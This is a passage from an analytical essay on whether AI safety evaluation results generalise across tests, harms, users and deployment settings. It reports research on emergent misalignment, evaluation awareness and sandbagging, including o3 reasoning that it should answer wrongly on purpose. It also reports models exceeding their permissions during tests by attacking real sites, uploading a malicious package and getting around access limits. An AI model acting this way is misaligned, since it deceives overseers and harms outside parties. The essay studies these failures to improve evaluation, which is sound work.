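Generalizability theory, another method from educational testing, asks whether models would keep their relative positions if the evaluator swapped the tests for others of the same sort. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, describe its main coefficient as signal divided by signal plus noise:

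G = variation between models / (variation between models + noise)

The signal is how much models differ on average across all the tests an evaluator could have used. The noise comes from models doing relatively better on some tests than on others. If one model beats another on bias but loses to it on honesty, the winner depends on which tests the evaluator chose. A coefficient of 1 means that the choice of tests doesn't affect the models' relative positions, and 0 means that their average scores reflect no lasting difference between them.

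*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing and helping, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered on its own and in three harnesses. One let it reason in steps with simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate calls. The tests produced 60,112 scored answers.

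The coefficient, G, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimated variance between models was 6.9 squared percentage points and the noise variance was about 20.6, so G = 6.9 / (6.9 + 20.6). The corresponding standard deviations were about 2.6 percentage points between models and about 4.5 for noise.

The interval is so wide because the calculation used only five models. Gringras left out Gemini because the wrong version had answered the sycophancy questions. Of the five, Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe answers 80.5% of the time, while the other four ranged from 66.8% to 70.5%. Gringras obtained the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from these five, allowing repeats. About a third of such draws, (4/5)⁵, leave out Opus, so the models in them differ very little. Opus was also the main model Gringras used to build the test software, which may have favoured it. Other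 reasonable versions of the analysis gave coefficients from 0.00 to 0.58. These data can't rule out a general factor as strong as the one Petrova and Burden found, but they provide little support for one.

The first two harnesses each changed the overall rate of safe answers by less than 1 point. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, at least partly because most of its separate calls did not include the multiple-choice options. These averages can hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce had almost no average effect, but it made Opus 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 18.8 points better.

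Adding more tasks of the same kind would do little to make model rankings more reliable. Hardy and colleagues, who studied tests of agents' capabilities rather than their safety, estimated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by less than 0.1. They estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise it from 0.44 to 0.75. Gringras's projection for 12 safety benchmarks and eight harnesses is lower, at 0.51.

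### Large gaps between kinds of harm

A model that rarely helps with one kind of wrongdoing can often help with another. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open models for help with seven kinds of wrongdoing. On average, they gave substantial help with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking and 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems. Mistral Nemo helped with 26.7% of the trafficking requests and every surveillance request. Llama 3.3 never helped with environmental crime but helped with 51.7% of the surveillance requests. Even within labour abuse, the models' average rate of help ranged from zero for exploiting migrants to 84% for monitoring workers.

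Bugaud chose the subjects to contrast harms that have dedicated criminal laws with harms that don't, so the gaps between them may be larger than between harms picked at random. Five commercial models, tested through GitHub's Copilot, gave far less help overall, but again helped most with scientific fraud (16.4%) and surveillance (9.4%). Copilot's own instructions and filters may account for some of the refusals.

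A broader survey, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026), found a gap of similar size. Models responded safely to 95.7% of prompts about misinformation but only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool, and each topic had only 25 prompts. The survey's privacy rule also forbids any text falsely attributed to a real person, a restriction some developers may never have adopted. Part of the gap may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a failure.

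Results like these show that a failure *rate* doesn't carry over from one harm to another, but the failures may still be related. Bugaud's five models ranked in a similar order on all seven subjects, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 between subjects. All 21 correlations were positive, which Bugaud calculates would happen by chance less than once in two million times. That calculation assumes the correlations are independent, but they all come from the same seven rankings of five models, so the evidence is much weaker than the figure suggests. Still, a model that was more lax about trafficking than most of the others was probably more lax about surveillance too.

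### Strong correlation, weak prediction

The choice of models to compare largely explains the remaining conflict between a strong general factor and the poor performance of single scores. Here are invented failure rates for eight models.

| | Reveals private data | Misleads the user |
|---|---|---|
| Good models A, B, C, D | 2%, 2%, 6%, 6% | 2%, 6%, 2%, 6% |
| Poor models E, F, G, H | 42%, 42%, 46%, 46% | 42%, 46%, 42%, 46% |

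Across all eight models, the correlation between revealing private data and misleading users is 0.99. If you know only that a model reveals private data 44% of the time, you can safely predict that it often misleads users. But among the four good models, the correlation is zero. Two of them reveal private data 6% of the time and two reveal it 2% of the time, yet each pair misleads users in 4% of cases on average. The overall correlation comes entirely from the difference between the groups.

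Real models show something similar. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a task, a safe tool that kept returning errors, and a harmful tool they were told not to use. It then increased the pressure, for example by tightening deadlines. Models that used the harmful tool more often in biosecurity also tended to use it more often in cybersecurity, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 12 models. The table lists the four models with the lowest biosecurity rates and two with high rates.

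| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7% | 16.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 4.3% | 31.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 86.0% |

Among the first four, the correlation drops to about 0.28. Four models are too few to give that number much weight, but someone choosing between o3 and o4-mini on their biosecurity results would pick o4-mini, which used the harmful tool twice as often as o3 in cybersecurity. Capability doesn't explain the agreement across all 12 models, since it was almost unrelated to how often they used the harmful tool (a correlation of about 0.10).

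The hospital's supplier has probably chosen from among the better models already, so it is like someone comparing A with D. A general factor could have helped it reject E to H, but is much less useful now. In Petrova and Burden's ranking, 13 of the 24 models fall within 0.55 points of one another on the five-point scale. The best models also have weak spots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first overall and scored 4.88 for safety, but only 4.03 for robustness to attacks.

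### When training spreads a narrow failure

Unlike comparisons between finished models, training experiments can show whether one failure causes another, because researchers start with a well-behaved model and change one thing.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training using only code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (recounted in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other models and other training material, including bad advice.

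Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment that presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. The model must therefore have picked up something from the apparent purpose of writing the code. Training it to slip flaws into users' programs without warning them seems to have taught it to behave like a bad assistant in general.

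Experiments on models' internal states support this idea. The same paper describes a small set of internal directions that existed before the extra training and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data all strengthened. When the researchers removed these directions from the model's activity throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added them to a model that had received no bad training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. These results are much stronger evidence of a common cause than a correlation between benchmark scores, at least for failures that arise in this way.

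Misbehaviour learned from bad examples doesn't spread evenly to other behaviours. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tracked eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixtures of failures. For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers also trained a comparison model on good answers to the same prompts, and those models showed almost no increase in misalignment. The bad answers were therefore responsible, rather than the subject matter or the extra training itself.

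In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Its score on an honesty test fell much less, from 56.3% to 46.2%. One method of pushing the model's internal states towards honesty raised that score to 79.4% but still left 24.2% of answers misaligned, which suggests that the two problems overlap but are not the same. Some of this unevenness can be predicted before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal response to a question to partly predict how the trained model would do on it.

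Ordinary training can produce the effect by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to cheat in the company's own training tasks, earning high scores without doing the work as intended. Learning to cheat led the models to misbehave in other ways too. Safety training based on chat conversations then fixed their behaviour in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Gringras cites this result as evidence that safety may not carry over between uses.

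*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same weakness in three other repairs: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour. After any of these, a model could look normal in standard tests but still become broadly misaligned when something in the context triggered it, and the triggers were hard to predict.

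Context can produce broad misbehaviour without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), models read harmful answers about finance or sports and then answered unrelated questions. Presenting the harmful answers as demonstrations to continue raised broad misalignment by about 30 percentage points over presenting the same text another way. The same model might behave normally in a new session without those demonstrations.

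### Telling a general disposition from a local gap

A successful jailbreak is weak evidence of a general disposition. It shows that a particular wording got past the model's refusals, and the benchmark results suggest that refusal is only weakly related to truthfulness. Mistakes caused by incompetence, such as misreading a Swahili drug name, are also weak evidence about the model's honesty.

Bugaud tested whether models help with harms they can identify by asking the same models both to analyse each harm and to assist with it. Models identified the harm but still helped in 79% of surveillance cases, compared with only 4% of trafficking cases. Failure to recognise the harm can't explain this help. But the gap between the two areas shows that when a model helps with a harm it has identified in one area, that is not a reliable sign that it will do so in another.

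A narrow failure is stronger evidence of other failures when it appears without an attack and training has rewarded the model for it, especially if the training examples suggest an assistant that deceives or harms its users. Suppose a supplier fine-tuned a hospital's model on old chat logs in which staff gave careless drug advice. If the model then gave similar advice, that would only show that it had learned from the logs. If it also started hiding its errors or revealing patient records, the supplier would have evidence of a broader problem.

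To find out, the supplier should run the same unrelated tests on the model before fine-tuning, the model after fine-tuning, and a version trained on corrected answers to the same questions. Some tests should be agent tasks, and some should include text that resembles the old logs, because a model that behaves well in ordinary chat can still misbehave when its context looks like its training data.

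## Harms tied to one setting, and the gap between tests and live use

Most of the tests so far classified an answer as harmful or harmless based on its text. This works for answers that would be dangerous for almost anyone to have, such as a plan for trafficking people, but less well for medical advice, because the same advice can help one reader and injure another.

### One answer, two readers

Suppose a pharmacist and a patient at home both ask an assistant for the highest daily dose of a strong painkiller, and it gives each the correct figure for patients under observation in hospital. The pharmacist is checking someone's prescription, knows how well that person's kidneys work and can refuse to dispense the drug. The patient already takes another medicine with the same ingredient and assumes the figure is safe for them. The same accurate answer is safe to give the pharmacist but not the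 patient. It would be dangerous for a different reason if the patient were thinking of suicide.

Harm also depends on local law and custom. Where shops sell the drug without a prescription, there may be no pharmacist to notice the second medicine. A wrong figure is more likely to reach a patient in a hospital where nurses are allowed to change a dose themselves than in one where they must ask a doctor.

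Safeguards outside the model can change how much harm its errors cause, even when its error rate stays the same. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose in 1% of its answers, and pharmacists catch nine in ten of these errors while patients catch one in ten. Wrong doses then go uncaught in 0.1% of answers to pharmacists and 0.9% of answers to patients. Testing only the model's answers would measure the 1% error rate but not how often users miss the errors.

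Real professionals may catch fewer errors than this imaginary pharmacist. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI system that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Its advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. If both figures cover the same encounters, the advice followed the guidelines and was still harmful in at least 6.8% of them. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice 59% of the time, or in about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

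Advice can follow a guideline and still be wrong for the patient. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran a model on real British patient data and found that it usually failed because it misjudged the context, not because it lacked knowledge of the drugs. For example, it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how clinics work. A test of drug facts would miss most of these failures. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) adds that the right decision depends on the patient's preferences, how much uncertainty they will tolerate and what the health system can offer, none of which a judge can learn from the answer alone.

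### Testers and users who differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two studies relevant to how far such results apply to other uses. One, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), evaluated a medical assistant that educates patients, follows up on their care and helps with administration, but does not diagnose. The study covered over 307,000 calls across four versions of the assistant, and more than 6,000 US nurses and doctors took part. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to 99.38% in the latest. The rate of potential severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to zero.

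*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper from Hippocratic AI, reports that clinicians talked to the system and flagged problems before it was deployed. The 99.38% is therefore a test result, not a success rate with patients, although the company's earlier web page, *Clinical Research*, describes the calls as "real patient calls". Patients may leave out details that a nurse testing the system would know to mention, and may believe a wrong dose that the nurse would recognise.

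The developers also used the errors testers found to improve the next version. The gains are good evidence that this process works for the sort of call these clinicians made, and a similar programme would probably help another medical product. But we can't assume the same final error rate for Swahili-speaking nurses asking about drug doses, because the users, task and health system would all be different.

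In the other study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked them questions with checkable answers. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, with increases of 4.9 points for general knowledge and 8.6 for medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.

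The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The warm tone, rather than the extra training, therefore seems to be responsible for the gap.

Ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest scored about as well on general knowledge and mathematics. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal and truthfulness are only weakly related.

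The warm models did worse in all five cases, so a supplier who makes an assistant more comforting should check whether it has become less accurate. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. When Ibrahim and colleagues used the system prompt instead of training to make models warmer, the effect was smaller and less consistent. The gap also varied with the kind of user, and it might be wider for a frightened patient than for a nurse who asks a neutral question about a dose.

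Some harms appear only over long or repeated conversations. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes documented cases in which chatbots affirmed a user's thoughts of homicide over more than 5,000 messages, encouraged suicide over several sessions, and reinforced psychotic beliefs for weeks. A test that scores single replies can miss these harms because each reply may look mild by itself.

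These cases are a warning for any product that vulnerable people confide in over a long period, including companion chatbots and apps for patients. They show that such harm can happen, but not how often, since nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. They are less relevant to a hospital assistant that nurses use briefly to look up doses. If nurses started confiding in it after bad shifts, however, the hospital would need to worry about the same harms, even though the product had not changed.

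### Harms missing from the list

Evaluators can test for a harm only if someone has thought of it. Gaikwad, whose small multilingual experiment came up earlier, uses this to argue that automated attackers' better benchmark scores don't show that human testers are unnecessary. A benchmark's designers decide in advance which harms, attacks and situations it covers, and their choices reflect their own language, laws and institutions. An automated attacker can search that list faster and at lower cost than people can, but it can't detect what the list is missing. Gaikwad calls the mismatch between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap".

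Gaikwad draws parallels with two other fields. Cryptographers spent years checking the mathematics of security systems before Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993 and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation and human procedures. In medicine, US regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. As with the pulse oximeters, the tests were sound for the people they covered but did not show the risks to everyone else.

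The medical parallel fits the hospital because an English test can be sound and still not cover its nurses. The parallel is weaker in two respects. Bodies change slowly, so a drug trial in women stays useful for years, while a new model version can make a careful local test out of date within months. The people left out of a drug trial are usually easy to identify, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model.

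The pulse oximeter case also suggests that getting a gap fixed can be harder than finding it. Researchers had documented the error by 2005, but the devices were still misleading doctors in 2020. More varied testers would have helped only if someone had acted on their findings.

Medicine also protects patients by monitoring products after release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) cites a US database of medical device incidents, where reports of failures that differed by race led to new guidance on whom trials should include. Gaikwad replies that AI incident databases rely mainly on English-language news, so harm to a Swahili speaker is less likely to reach them. A developer that quickly fixed every reported problem could still miss such harms.

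Gaikwad's own experiment supports only part of the argument. Besides the eight unsafe answers in Swahili, the model gave 27 unsafe answers to 300 requests in four other languages. But all the requests came from an existing English benchmark, so an automated process found these failures using a list of harms developers had already written. The failures are evidence of a gap in language coverage, not of harms missing from the list. As a better test, Gaikwad proposes comparing an automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list with evaluators from the places concerned. If the attacker found local harms at the same rate as the evaluators, the argument would fail.

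*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) aims to include local harms in safety testing. Researchers with knowledge of the region wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and traditional remedies, including 125 harmless ones for comparison. Native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, and ten models each answered all 6,000 translated prompts. GPT-4o, acting as judge, labelled 18.7% of the answers unsafe and 18.4% refusals. The two worst models, both small and fairly old, had unsafe rates close to half.

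In the study, only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages, but that is a very demanding standard. If each label independently matched the prompt's usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match for about 12% of prompts (0.84¹²). Errors by GPT-4o, which judged the answers, also lower the figure. If it mislabelled one answer in ten at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels only about 28% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so its errors probably explain some of the inconsistency.

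The IndicSafe findings about caste and religion are relevant to other products that serve the same communities, but a hospital with Swahili-speaking nurses can learn very little from them. The prompts on health misinformation come closest to the hospital's needs, though the local remedies and rumours would differ. The hospital can copy the method, but its clinicians should write the prompts in Swahili from the start, whereas the IndicSafe prompts were first written in English.

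### When a model can tell that it is a test

Even if a test has the right language, users and harms, the model may be able to tell that it is a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It can hide a failure if the model behaves more carefully than it would in real use. It can also cause a failure if the model does something harmful because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness on ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and alignment, and compared the results with real ChatGPT conversations.

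| | Tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons, unprompted, that someone is testing it | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how its work is overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, and the other two show whether it raises the subject unprompted. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called "solution". A model may recognise an exam question without behaving any differently, but its reasoning about tests and oversight sometimes seemed to affect its decisions. This happened more often in alignment tests than in imitations of real conversations.

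A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so "should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score looked the same as if it had never considered it.

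Sandbagging matters most when a low score is taken as evidence of safety, as in a test of whether a model could help with an attack. Low scores can also have other causes, such as faults in the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was, and agent tests in which broken tools accounted for half or more of the failures. To tell sandbagging from these other causes, an evaluator has to read the records of what the model did, and even then the model's written reasoning may leave out the real reasons for its behavior.

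Evaluation awareness makes a perfect score hard to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI reported on a test it built after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra could have really improved, but a model that recognised the test would get the same result. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

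### Failures that a test causes

Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). But the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code.

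A belief, based on the false instructions, that the target company was imaginary can't fully explain the attack in one incident. Anthropic edited the record of that incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but attacked anyway.

The experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. It started from a single incident, and the model still had instructions to carry out an attack. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and notes that the models sometimes tried to stop the task. That view is reasonable for these incidents, but it doesn't settle whether milder forms of overstepping occur elsewhere.

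They do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
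- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

Anthropic considers these much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents and says the effects were minimal. But it saw such actions both in evaluations and when its own staff used Claude, so artificial tests can't have caused all of them. A hospital whose assistant can submit forms or reach outside records therefore has reason to test for the same behaviour, though the account doesn't include a rate that the hospital could apply to its own product.

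Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders, but it may also make the evaluations less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

An evaluator can find out whether a test is causing failures or hiding them by running the same tasks in two versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If a model fails 2 of 100 tasks in the obvious test and 10 in the realistic version, the obvious test has hidden at least 8 failures. If the numbers were reversed, it would have caused at least 8. The model could also fail equally often in both versions but on different tasks, so the evaluator has to compare the results task by task.

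### Forecasts checked against live traffic

A more direct way to measure the gap between tests and live use is to predict a failure rate before release and check it afterwards. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models. They took recent conversations between people and an older model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each problem was the forecast. After release, the same grader measured the rates in live conversations. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

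Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates, measured on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also had a set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused failures before. On these kinds, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is evidence against using a red team's collection of hard cases to predict whether a new version will be safer in everyday use.

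The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in any model, so even a crude forecast would get their order roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. However, it beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

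One forecast was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less. They estimate that without those differences, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the live rate.

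Because the same grader produced the forecasts and the live rates, its mistakes could affect both in the same way. If the grader consistently missed a problem, that problem would look rare both before and after release, and the forecast would appear accurate. The agreement between forecasts and live rates also concerns what the model wrote, not what happened to the people who read it, so it can't be used to answer the pharmacist-and-patient question.

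Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%. This suggests that evaluators can test an unreleased model realistically without letting it act on live systems, at least for coding at OpenAI.

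The hospital can't use OpenAI's forecasts because they exclude business customers, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on the models. But the hospital's supplier could use the same method by replaying nurses' anonymized past conversations. More recent and representative conversations give better forecasts. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better only 64% of the time.

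Replaying old conversations will still miss rare failures and those that arise from new uses. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a million, and a hospital has far fewer than that. Old conversations also can't show how nurses will use a tool they have never had. The hospital therefore needs reports from users after release. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed user feedback on a live system that writes up medical visits, and found signs of safety problems, especially with medication and treatment. But users can only report the errors they notice, and clinicians in the Kenyan study often followed the harmful advice.

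## How far one finding should move an evaluator's estimate

Before the hospital saw the tester's transcript, its staff would have had some idea, however rough, of how likely their assistant was to have the same flaw. How far the transcript should move that estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the finding is if the assistant has the flaw than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate in terms of odds:

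odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose 5% of hospital assistants have the flaw, and the tester's attack works on the matching chatbot 40% of the time when the assistant has the flaw and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Of 200 assistants, 10 have the flaw, and the attack works on the chatbots of 4 of them. It also works on the chatbots of 19 of the other 190. A successful attack therefore raises the probability that the assistant has the flaw from 5% to 4 in 23, or about 17%. This is equivalent to multiplying the initial odds of 0.053 by a likelihood ratio of 4, which gives odds of about 0.21.

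If the attack works on nearly every chatbot, the ratio might be only 1.1, and the estimate would rise from 5% to about 5.5%. The transcript could be just as alarming in either case.

A failed attack on the chatbot is also evidence. In the first example, the attack fails 60% of the time against a flawed assistant and 90% of the time against a sound one. The ratio of those rates, 0.67, lowers the estimated probability that the assistant is flawed from 5% to 3.4%.

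### What a clean result supports

Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 requests in AdvBench, an evaluator can put its failure rate below about 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that fails on a share p of requests will pass n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when n is 520 and p is 0.57%. A model with any higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The bound holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the 520.

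Doctors have a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983. After n trials without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n, or 0.58% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a complication, provided they had more than 30 cases.

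To get a likelihood ratio rather than an upper limit, Kaur compares the hypothesis that the system fails at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it fails half as often. The table shows the ratios for 520 independent requests. Ratios below 1 favour the lower rate.

| Worrying rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Ratio for a clean result | Ratio for exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
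| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five of the 520 requests, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%, because a system with that rate would usually pass too. Comparing each rate with half that rate is a demanding test. If each rate were instead compared with a system that never fails, the ratio for a clean result would equal the chance in the second column, but a clean result would still be hardly any evidence against the rarest harms.

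Kaur also argues that above a certain rate a clean result outweighs a single failure. This is true of the size of the evidence, but it can mislead because both results may favour the lower rate. If the worrying rate is 1%, for example, one failure in 520 favours the lower rate too, because we would expect about five. The two results favour different rates, with the clean result the stronger evidence, only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. A clean result is also weak evidence that a model can never produce a harmful answer.

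How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the hospital thinks that using an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. It should then go ahead only if the odds that the assistant is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, it needs a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 0.01. By Kaur's formula, that takes 915 independent requests if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

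How far a finding should move an estimate also depends on prior beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an old contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had one. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. But suppose an analyst expected the new agent to resemble the old one, with an average estimate of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, that analyst's upper limit is 0.11%.

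Most of the gap between 1.8% and 0.11% comes from the belief that the new agent resembles the old one, which already assumes that results carry over. An evaluator who expects a new model version to be about as safe as the last can reach a very low estimate from a short clean test, but would have been badly wrong about Fable 5.1 if its jump in persuasion failures was real. A supposedly neutral starting belief doesn't avoid the problem, since Winkler and colleagues found that the usual choices give upper limits on the failure rate ranging from nearly zero to 13% after 20 clean trials.

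### When 520 prompts count as fewer

The upper bound of 0.57% assumes that each request is an independent trial. Benchmark authors often write several requests by rewording one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 requests came from 52 templates with ten versions each, and the ten versions always passed or failed together, the test would have only 52 independent trials and the upper bound would be about 5.6%.

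Real families are less uniform than that. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

effective number of requests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit rises to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the families for the final figure.

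Repeated answers to one request raise a similar problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 recorded a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users encounter the rate per response, which Kaur notes cannot be calculated from what Anthropic published. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

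Testing more requests doesn't correct for a judge that misses failures. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate becomes about 1.1%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges can fall to near chance when the attack, the model or the kind of harm changes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average. Adding requests doesn't reduce that part of the error, but it does shrink the margin of error given by the usual formula, so a very large test can look far more precise than it is.

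### Attacks that work on everything

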